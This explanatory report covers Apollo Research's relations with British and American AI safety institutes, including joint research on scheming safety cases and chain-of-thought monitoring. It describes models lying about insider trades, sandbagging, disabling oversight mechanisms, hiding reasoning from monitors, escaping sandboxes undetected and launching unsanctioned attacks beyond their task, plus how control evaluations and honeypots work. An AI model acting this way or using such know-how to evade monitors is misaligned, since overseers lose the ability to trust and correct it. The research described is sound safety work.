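# Apollo Research's relations with the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI safety institutes

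## The organisations and the formal agreements between them

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, started in London in May 2023, a few months before the UK government opened its own institute for testing advanced AI. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, the British institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its American counterpart has been renamed twice. Apollo's best-documented formal ties with the two institutes are a partnership and a paid contract in Britain and membership of a large consortium in the United States, all dating from between October 2023 and May 2024.

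### What Apollo tests for

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, while hiding its aims or abilities. It does this mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

To test whether a model would hide how good it is at arithmetic, an evaluator can give it the same exam twice. In the first run, the files the model has to read include a memo warning that the company will remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scores above 50 per cent. The second run has no memo. If the model scores 95 without the memo and 45 with it, and assures the user both times that it did its best, that is evidence of scheming. A model that lowered its score and openly explained why would be behaving oddly, but it would not be scheming, because it would have hidden nothing.

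The exam measures a tendency. To test capability, the evaluator would instead instruct the model to underperform without getting caught, and see whether it could. A model may be able to deceive but never do so unprompted, so measuring its capability does not establish its tendency, or the reverse. Apollo's documents from 2023 and 2024 also use an older term, deceptive alignment, for the closely related worry that a model might appear to share its developers' goals while holding different ones.

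Apollo was small when governments first took an interest in it. In its first annual report, Apollo Research (2024) described growing from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, with funding from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. Its leaders spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected. Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, its current account of itself, lists a San Francisco office and a change of legal form to a public benefit corporation under 2026. This is an American type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the owners' returns.

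Apollo works for companies as well as governments. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024, reports running evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025, and now offers a tool called Watcher that monitors coding agents. A government institute that works with Apollo therefore works with a firm that also serves the companies the institute examines. This is attractive because few outsiders know the models as well as Apollo does, but it also gives Apollo a commercial interest in staying on good terms with developers.

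### The British institute

The UK body began in mid-2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small research team inside the science department, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced models), who had three years of experience. By the end of October, the team had 150 years of combined experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) still called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, because it could not match what companies paid. Working with outside partners was a way to make up for the shortage of researchers.

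The Taskforce also needed models to test. In June 2023 several large AI companies had promised the government early and deeper access to theirs. The promise was not legally binding, and access has remained voluntary since.

In late October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute that would continue the Taskforce's work. It opened in November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its place within government is a little unclear. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, updated Parliament on its work through the Cabinet Office. In that statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. The institute that Apollo deals with today therefore depends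 far less on outside expertise than the Taskforce did.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), less than four months after the UK dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name.

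The name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a report of 8 November. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. That makes it harder for an outside organisation such as Apollo to know who will act on what it sends the centre.

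### Access to companies' models

As of late November 2026, neither the UK nor the US government could compel a developer to hand over a model for testing. President Trump signed an order covering the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies could choose to give US national security agencies early access, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check how the testing would work.

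The UK institute briefly lost access to new models in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, made the stronger claim that the administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The British testers had to wait in either case, but the milder account fits better with a voluntary American scheme.

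Narayan told Parliament that the UK government had worked with the labs and the US government to keep the institute's access to models. It had to negotiate because the institute has no legal right to that access. The talks ran from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By 12 October the institute was again evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

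*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute is not a regulator. It says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The ten gaps it lists in the UK's arrangements include the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment.

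That may change. In October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services such as energy and water. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece against the clause, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model. Narayan had described the government's aims more modestly, as reporting near misses and understanding loss-of-control risks. Smith also refers to powers for the government in general, not for the institute specifically. A month after the amendment appeared, the committee still counted access powers as missing.

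Neither institute can give Apollo a right to examine a model, because both depend on developers' goodwill and have no such right themselves. Any access Apollo has had to unreleased models must ultimately have come from the developers' consent.

### Partner, contractor, member

Cavanaugh and Camilleri place Apollo in an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around the UK institute and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. That is a fair description of the British industry, but it does not show whether the institute paid Apollo, or whether Apollo advised it or merely worked nearby. Apollo also began about a month before the institute's predecessor, Hogarth's Taskforce. The Taskforce said it was 18 weeks old at the end of October 2023, which means it started in late June.

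Apollo's partnership with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce is the oldest of the ties, and both sides have confirmed it. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Hogarth (2023) announced in *Frontier AI Taskforce* new partnerships with Apollo and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for AI governance. These brought the Taskforce's network to 11 organisations, including the research organisation RAND, the security firm Trail of Bits and the evaluator ARC Evals (now METR), which were already partners.

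The Frontier AI Taskforce devoted three sentences of its announcement to Apollo. It described Apollo as an AI safety organisation that studies how language models behave and work inside, with the aim of evaluating dangerous failures such as deceptive alignment. It also said the two had "been working" together to understand the risks of loss of human control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The tense suggests that the work began before the announcement. The work was probably connected with the summit, where loss of control was one of four themes for the Taskforce's demonstrations and where Apollo's demonstration of a deceptive model appeared.

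The Taskforce did not spell out any obligations under the partnership. It gave a topic for Apollo but no payment, deliverable or end date. The entry for OpenMined was slightly more concrete, since it committed the two sides to developing and deploying technical infrastructure. The Taskforce used "partner" broadly, for RAND as well as for a start-up with around seven staff. Some of these partnerships may have involved payment, but the label alone is not evidence that they did.

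In its May 2024 report, Apollo Research wrote that the UK institute had contracted it to develop deception evaluations as part of their partnership. Elsewhere in the report, Apollo described the work more precisely as building "deceptive capability evaluations" together with the institute. The partnership had therefore outlived the Taskforce and had at some point come to include paid work.

The institute was paying for tests of whether models can deceive, not whether they do so of their own accord. The two organisations were building the tests jointly, so the contract did not make Apollo an outside inspector assessing models for the government. Designing tests is also different from running them, and Apollo did not report that the institute had used these evaluations on any particular model.

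The contract obliged Apollo to do work and the institute to pay for it, which a partnership need not do. Apollo did not disclose the price, the start or end date, or the results. The contract must predate 29 May 2024, the date of the report. It probably dates from the preceding seven months, because Apollo named the client as the institute rather than the Taskforce, though Apollo may have used the new name for an older contract. Apollo did not name the clients of the two commercial contracts in its accounts, so it is unclear whether this was one of them. Apollo had also tested a service for OpenAI that lets customers fine-tune a model, or adapt it with further training, and had advised an unnamed AI lab on its safety policy.

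Apollo's tie to the US institute is much looser. On 8 February 2024 NIST announced the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of more than 200 organisations housed under the institute. It was set up to help with tasks in President Biden's executive order on AI, including guidelines for capability evaluations, risk management, watermarking and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). NIST's published list of founding members included Apollo, along with Anthropic, Apple, OpenAI, Google, Bank of America, the New York Public Library and the State of Kansas's technology office.

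The consortium's membership was so broad that little can be inferred about any one member from its inclusion. NIST set out what the consortium as a whole would work on but not what each member had to deliver, and it announced no payment to members. Membership gave Apollo a recognised place in the discussion of how to test AI, but did not make it an evaluator for the US government. Apollo did not need to be a member to advise NIST, and it also did so by responding to the agency's public requests for comment.

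Apollo still called itself a member of the consortium in May 2024, but that is firm evidence of membership only for the consortium's first months. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had listed the tasks the consortium was set up to support, and the institute that housed the consortium has since been renamed twice. The year-by-year history on Apollo Research's website runs to 2026 and mentions neither the consortium nor the British contract. But it covers only highlights, so the omissions are weak evidence that either tie has ended.

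## Joint research, shared software and staff movement

### The Bletchley demonstration

On 1 November 2023, two days after the Taskforce announced its partnership with Apollo, leaders from governments, civil society and AI companies at the Bletchley summit saw a demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-4 traded on inside information and then lied about it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the test, in which GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio. Its manager emailed to warn that the company was doing badly and needed a better next quarter, and another employee passed on an insider tip about a trade likely to be very profitable. When the model later reported to the manager, its written reasoning sometimes included a decision to hide the tip and give an account that would not raise suspicion.

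The test was a simulation, so no real trades took place. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the behaviour as consistent and says GPT-4 maintained its account when asked directly about the trade. The technical report, however, called the result an "existence proof" from a single example and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice. These statements are compatible, since a model may lie regularly in one scenario designed to tempt it and rarely elsewhere.

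The demonstration was Apollo's own research on a government stage. Researchers from Apollo and the UK institute began to publish together a year later.

### How to argue that a model is not scheming

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already write them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that might be scheming. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo. Tomek Korbak was the only one from the UK institute, and the others came from the evaluator METR, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere.

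They break the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Because the factors multiply, a developer needs strong evidence of a very low value for only one of them. Suppose a model has a one in two chance of being able to scheme, a one in ten chance of doing so if it can, and a one in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is one in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that any real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated.

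The most direct argument is that the model cannot scheme. To scheme, it must realise that someone with opposing goals has power over it, and then play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's mind. A developer would support the argument by showing that the model fails tests of this kind of reasoning. But a scheming model has a reason to fail such tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Showing that the model cannot sandbag would rule this out, but sandbagging itself takes scheming ability, so the argument would be circular.

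One way around this is to train the model on correct answers to half the test questions and then test it on the other half. After this training, faking incompetence on the remaining questions should be very hard. The method works best for multiple-choice questions. In a long task, the model's own earlier steps can lead to situations unlike its training examples, and Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could detect the difference and resume sandbagging. The method also fails if the "correct" answers came from a model that was already sandbagging.

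A developer could instead argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm even if it schemes. The developer would then have to test for abilities such as hacking, sabotaging AI research or manipulating powerful people, and identify every important route to catastrophe. There is no agreed procedure for checking that the developer has identified them all.

Balesni and colleagues work through an imaginary case in which both arguments fail. An AI company wants to use an agent internally to produce training data for other models, including one that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can do work that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and it passes many of the tests for scheming and sabotage. When told to slip its own cryptocurrency wallet address into the training data, so that the finished model would misdirect payments, it succeeds about half the time. The company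 then has to show that its safeguards would stop the agent even if the agent tried to get round them.

The remaining factor is whether a model that could scheme would actually do so. A developer can test this with "honeypots", fake opportunities to misbehave, such as an apparent chance to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Good behaviour in a honeypot is reassuring only if the model was not behaving well for show. The paper also considers a model that takes only one in 10,000 good opportunities to misbehave. The imaginary company runs 1,000 honeypots, which would have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching such a model. In a long deployment, with many more opportunities, the same model could do harm repeatedly. Balesni and colleagues therefore accept arguments about a model's intentions only as support for a case that rests mainly on other arguments.

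The paper acknowledges that developers could not yet make a convincing safety case. Many of the assumptions remained unproven, and researchers did not agree on what evidence would prove them. Apollo's summary, *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), adds that the work lacked crucial details a strong safety case would need. The paper is a research agenda and gave the UK institute no method it could apply to a model straight away.

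The summary also describes the safety arguments Apollo expected developers to make in the near future. OpenAI's o1-preview could already do some basic scheming, but it did so in readable text that a developer could monitor. A safety case could therefore rest partly on monitoring that text and showing that the model could not scheme without the text revealing it. If models learned to scheme without leaving readable evidence, developers would need to monitor their internal workings instead, and no technique for doing so was robust enough.

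### Why written reasoning helps, and why it may stop helping

The following July, researchers from Apollo and the UK institute wrote about that dependence on readable text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. Korbak, of the UK institute, and Apollo's Mikita Balesni were equal first authors in a group of about 40, which included five more people from the UK institute, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wrote as individuals, so the paper is not an official position of the institute or of Apollo.

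Their case for monitoring starts from how most current models work. These models, called transformers, pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers for each word, or piece of a word, that they write, so they can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in a single pass. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, a model has to write something down and read it again. Similarly, most people can do a few steps of long multiplication in their heads but need paper for the rest.

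For a hard enough task, then, some of the model's reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually read this reasoning because models learn to write from human language. If the most dangerous acts, such as sabotage that avoids detection, need long planning, a monitor that reads the text has a chance of catching the plan before the model carries it out. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks that don't require it, but developers can rely on that much less.

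Korbak and colleagues point out several gaps in the argument. The text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. Some harmful acts may need little planning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. A clean transcript is therefore weak evidence of safety whenever the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

Even the readable text may not last. Heavy training that rewards only correct final answers could make a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers could also damage the reasoning by training on it directly. If they penalise reasoning that looks bad, for example, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Rewarding pleasant final answers could have a similar but weaker effect, since the same network usually writes both the answer and the reasoning. New designs might also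 let models reason at length internally without writing any of it down.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask developers to preserve readable reasoning in every case, because training on the reasoning might sometimes make a model safer. They also made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, since embarrassing transcripts would give companies a reason to clean up the text.

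### What the UK institute found in 2026

The UK institute (AISI) has since tested whether this is happening. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how the foundations of AI oversight might erode. By December, the institute had results from testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

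The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

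In another test, the institute put models in a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, and had them try to escape. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the rounds in which the model refused, which were 64 per cent of the total, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16 per cent of all rounds. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

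In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes of the first two trends. Better text prediction and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. The team expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

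This makes the near-term safety case that Apollo described in 2024 harder to build. That case relied partly on showing that a model could not reason at length without leaving readable traces, and GPT-6 Astra can now solve a fair amount of competition mathematics without leaving them. Planning sabotage is a different task from solving competition problems, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But the institute saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own.

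### Inspect

Apollo also uses Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for building and running evaluations. A tester writes the tasks, decides which tools the model may use, and specifies how to score the results. Inspect then runs the test on the chosen model and records what happened. For example, a tester could run the arithmetic exam described earlier, with and without the warning memo, on several companies' models and compare the transcripts without rebuilding the exam for each model.

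Apollo adopted Inspect in November 2024. This suits a small company that tests many developers' models, because it has less of its own software to maintain and other organisations that use Inspect can rerun its tests with little extra work. AISI has continued to release its tools, and in June 2026 it announced that it was opening up parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. Since anyone can download Inspect, Apollo's use of it shows a shared way of working but doesn't indicate whether Apollo has privileged access to the institute or to models.

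### Criticism from inside the institute

In the same month as the paper on written reasoning, 12 other researchers at the UK institute published a sharp critique of research on scheming. Summerfield and colleagues compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers grew attached to their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and often cued the signs they hoped to see. The psychologist Herb Terrace discredited much of their work by recording and counting every sign his chimpanzee, Nim, made.

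Several of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues discuss are by Apollo or include Apollo researchers as authors. They complain that the field leans on anecdotes, and cite Apollo's 2025 note on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could tell that it was being tested. Apollo warned in the note that the analysis was less rigorous than a published paper. Summerfield and colleagues praise the warning but observe that others go on to cite such work as firmer evidence than it is.

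The critics also complain of missing hypotheses and control conditions, which are comparison runs that would reveal a more ordinary explanation. This criticism seems weaker against Apollo, because most of the examples come from other groups. The critics themselves report that one Apollo experiment included the same kind of comparison as the arithmetic exam, and that the model did worse when it had been warned about high scores.

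Their objection to the theory behind the tests is more serious for Apollo. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo's best-known study, researchers told a model to pursue a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism so that it could keep pursuing the goal. Summerfield and colleagues ask whether this is scheming or just obedience to a forceful instruction. They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody.

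That is a good objection to claims about how often models would scheme in normal use. It is weaker against the insider trading test, where the manager's email asked for better results and the model came up with the lie itself. The critics would still reply that a model can play the role of a dishonest trader, and that this reveals little about how it behaves when it isn't playing a role.

The last complaint is about language, such as Apollo's statement that models "understand that they are scheming". Hobbhahn had also co-written a paper on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In that study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

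Newer evidence has narrowed that gap. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of rounds in one 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Whether this counts as "knowing" is still debatable, but testers have to allow for it when interpreting good behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. They accepted that the ape comparison does not hold in one respect, since AI models are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not. They took their definition of scheming from the safety-case paper that Korbak had written with Apollo. Two of the people they thanked for comments, Geoffrey Irving and Joseph Bloom, co-wrote the paper on written reasoning. The institute's researchers evidently disagreed about how much such tests prove, and some of them criticised Apollo's work in public despite the institute's earlier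 contract with Apollo.

### Where the institute's own tests overlap with Apollo's

The institute also runs the kind of tests Apollo specialises in. In an alignment case study, it tested four models for sabotage of research and found no confirmed cases. Balesni and colleagues had wanted safety cases to cover sabotage of AI research, among other dangers. The result is reassuring about the situations the institute tried, but the honeypot problem applies here too, because a model that recognises a test or misbehaves only rarely could pass.

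AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test, in which the institute asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The institute wanted to see whether the model would go beyond its instructions and attack other targets, for instance through software those targets depend on. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks affected no real systems. The institute had also turned off the filters that would normally block them.

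Like much of Apollo's work, this test measures a tendency, although a model that goes out of bounds openly is not scheming.

### Staff movement

One researcher probably moved from Apollo to the UK institute, judging by author lists. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill is listed under Apollo on the 2024 safety-case paper, and Nix Goldowsky-Dill is the second author of the institute's December 2026 report on monitoring. The surname is rare and the subjects are similar. Korbak and colleagues had cited 2025 work led by Goldowsky-Dill on models that recognise tests. The move is inferred because the institute's page for the report gives no affiliations.

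Korbak left the UK institute for OpenAI, not Apollo. In 2025 Korbak still had an email address at the British science department. The author list of the November 2026 study by Pachocki and others marks Korbak's contribution as work done while at OpenAI, which suggests Korbak has since moved again.

Neither joint paper has an author from the US institute, so the papers provide no evidence of staff moving between it and Apollo.

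## Advice to the US institute and its successor

Most of Apollo's documented advice to the US institute is in writing. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, often issues a request for information (RFI), a public call for written comments, before it drafts guidance. Anyone can reply. NIST's staff read the replies, sometimes hold discussions in working groups, publish a draft for further comment and then issue a final text, which is voluntary for companies.

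In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST promised to consider all relevant comments and post them online, but not to answer them. It said the comments "may inform" its work. A filed comment therefore shows that Apollo gave advice, but doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

### The 2024 comment

Apollo Research submitted comments in early 2024, when NIST asked for help with the tasks President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had given it. Apollo commented only on its speciality, testing the most capable general-purpose models. It began with definitions, because different groups were using the same words for different things.

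Auditing was the broadest term, covering evaluations as well as checks on a company's governance and legal compliance. Evaluation meant systematically measuring an AI system's properties, and included red-teaming and benchmarking. A red team searches for a capability and can show that it exists, but not how often it would appear in normal use. A benchmark estimates how likely a behaviour is across a certain range of inputs.

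The insider trading test was red-teaming, since it showed that GPT-4 could lie to its manager. To benchmark the same behaviour, a tester would have to give the model a wide range of ordinary trading tasks and count the lies. An official who confused red-teaming with benchmarking might take one striking demonstration as a measure of how often models lie.

Apollo then described its own testing in six steps. The evaluator defines the behaviour and how it could cause harm, then builds varied scenarios that have only that behaviour in common. A test for violent language, for example, needs some cases without negative sentiment, or it may measure negativity instead. Next, the evaluator repeats the test with different wording, because small differences in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. The remaining steps are to look for other explanations, report to whoever commissioned the work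 (and perhaps to a government institute), and invite outside criticism if the results are safe to publish.

As an example of looking for other explanations, Apollo described the trading test, in which GPT-4 had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning. Apollo worried that the scratchpad itself might lead the model to play a deceptive character, so it ran the test again without one. Apollo did not give the result in its comment. Researchers at the UK institute later found that much of the field lacked this kind of control condition.

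Apollo acknowledged the limits of these methods. When a test finds nothing, the model may lack the property or the test may be flawed. Nobody knew how much a test for manipulation revealed about deception, so evaluators could not say how many different tests they needed. Most tests covered only a model's inputs and outputs, which made it hard to check any theory of why the model misbehaved.

It also wanted independent red teams whose methods developers could not see, so that developers would fix the underlying problem and not just learn to pass the test. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Investigators of the crashes had found that much of the safety assurance was in effect left to Boeing.

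Apollo asked NIST for standard definitions, minimum rules for reporting results, international standards and checks on evaluators' competence. It also wanted a government agency, perhaps NIST, to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The agency could then see which evaluations had missed a danger. Standards that call for independent testing would bring work to firms like Apollo, but Apollo was also asking for scrutiny of evaluators, including itself.

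### Working groups and a visit

Apollo Research went further in a March 2024 post, *Our Work Advancing Scientific Understanding To Foster An Effective International Evaluation Ecosystem*, recommending that an agency like the US institute require companies to collect data on incidents. The institute would have needed new powers to do this.

As a consortium member, Apollo also announced that it would join NIST working groups on generative AI risk management, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It did not report what it contributed to them.

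Apollo had recently visited the United States to discuss the strengths and limits of evaluations and share its findings on deception. It led a session at a RAND event that US officials attended, and gave a presentation at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Apollo wrote that it had met "government officials", without naming their agencies. They may well have included staff from the US institute.

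### What NIST published

In July 2024, NIST published its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, as a supplement to its general framework. The reference list includes Apollo's technical report on the insider trading test, which is the clearest documented trace of Apollo's work in a NIST publication. NIST therefore knew of the research, but it may not have learned of it from Apollo's comment, because the report was already public and had featured at the Bletchley summit. NIST also acknowledged that responses to several RFIs had informed the document, without saying which ones.

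The guidance is quite different from what Apollo wanted. NIST listed 12 risks, including confident falsehoods, privacy breaches and help with making weapons, but not scheming or loss of control. It limited itself to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

An earlier version of the definition, reproduced by the National Law Review, came closer because one of its risks included "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The final definition omitted that phrase. The phrase may not have come from Apollo, since Biden's order had already mentioned models that evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

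NIST said that red teams often work with developers, whereas Apollo had stressed independence from them. Collaboration and independence are compatible if developers provide access without learning the red team's methods. NIST also recognised that there was no formal channel for reporting incidents and suggested that organisations consider writing guidelines for public reporting. Apollo had wanted a government agency to take charge.

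The US institute was meanwhile drafting its own guidance on people who deliberately misuse models (NIST, *Guidelines*, 2024). Scheming is a different problem because a scheming model can do harm without a malicious user.

### The national security memorandum

President Trump's AI Action Plan gave Apollo another opportunity to offer advice in 2025. The plan called for the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and CAISI to refine the military's responsible AI frameworks, and for a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. In October, Apollo's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommended requirements for the new guidance.

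The advice started from two existing military principles. A model should be reliable, meaning that it does what it is designed to do and nothing undesirable. It should also be governable, meaning that its operators can switch it off if it misbehaves. A scheming model could violate both principles.

No test can prove that a model is reliable, so Pistillo and Stix proposed something like a background check, in which testers look for evidence against the model. They would try to catch it doing any of eight things:

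- disabling its oversight
- copying what it believes are its own weights to somewhere else
- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task
- secretly passing on information
- gaming its scores
- covertly using a restricted tool
- lying

Testers might still miss a scheming model, so the memorandum adds control evaluations. In these, a red team acts as a misaligned model and tries to get past the safeguards, such as monitoring or human approval of important actions. The results are useful only if the red team is at least as good as the model would be at getting past the safeguards, and the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test.

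Agencies would first run both kinds of evaluation in a controlled environment, then repeat them in realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes, unclassified work. Before any testing, they would write down the failure rate they could accept.

Suppose an agency wants a model to sort documents and needs to know whether the model could also hack into computers. It decides in advance to accept no more than two confirmed cases of deliberate underperformance in 5,000 tests. Testers run each hacking exercise with and without a warning about high scores, as in the arithmetic exam. A single failure after the warning could be chance, so the testers repeat the exercise. If they confirm ten cases, the agency must reconsider whether to move on to realistic tests.

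If the model passes, it starts on unclassified documents while a weaker, trusted model monitors its output. When the monitor flags something suspicious, testers can recreate that moment in the lab and simulate thousands of continuations to see what the model might have done next. The model could still be hiding its hacking skills, so a red team also attacks the safeguards as a model with those skills would.

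Pistillo and Stix admitted that the science could not yet give a precise threshold. They thought failure rates could identify clearly intolerable results, and that the acceptable rate for uses such as warfighting might be zero. They would be more lenient if testers had given the model a conflicting goal and pushed it hard to pursue that goal. This partly answers the objection that Apollo's best-known study may have measured obedience. They had a weaker answer to the problem of models recognising tests, and acknowledged that convincing honeypots remain difficult to build in real deployments.

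The most practical proposal is for agencies to make an acceptable scheming rate a condition of a prototype's success, and to refuse a production contract to a model that fails. In mid-2025 the department had used flexible agreements, known as other transactions, to commission prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Buying models gives agencies leverage that CAISI lacks, because CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model for testing. CAISI would help write the rules, and the defence and intelligence agencies would do the testing.

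In December, Apollo found similar ideas in the annual defence authorisation bill, which had passed the House and was awaiting the Senate. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) welcomed a new team to standardise how the department assesses AI models, and a committee to prepare for AI that approaches or achieves general intelligence. Apollo wrote that some provisions "closely reflected" the principles of reliability and governability. But both principles in the memorandum came from existing government policy, so the resemblance is not evidence that Apollo influenced the bill.

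### The 2026 comment on AI agents

In January 2026 CAISI asked for advice on securing AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little or no human oversight. NIST listed three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that threaten security anyway, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. Apollo works mainly on the third. Eighteen months earlier, NIST had left such behaviour off its list of generative AI risks.

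On 22 March, Apollo Research's *NIST RFI* (2026) summarised the three groups of recommendations in Apollo's answer. Apollo first asked for faster progress in the science of testing for scheming and other misalignment, including ways to deal with evaluation awareness. It also asked for best practices that would give outside evaluators enough time and access. CAISI had asked how developers could assess agents and what they should tell companies that build on their models, but it had not asked about outside evaluators' access.

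Apollo also recommended work on AI control, particularly monitoring, which it considered feasible and potentially very rewarding. In its request, CAISI had included ways to monitor agents among the nine questions it most wanted answered. Apollo sells Watcher, so it stands to gain if agencies and companies follow this advice.

Finally, Apollo wanted more study of high-stakes settings such as defence, critical infrastructure and AI research, and of the tools and permissions agents might have there. CAISI had asked whether risks differ between internal and external deployment. Apollo warned that one internal use in particular, automating AI research inside the companies, could lead to loss of control.

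Most commenters had other priorities. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents. This is compatible with Apollo's advice, but NIST can add a section to a framework much sooner than researchers can solve evaluation awareness.

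In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Such a summary records what commenters wanted and does not commit CAISI to any of it.

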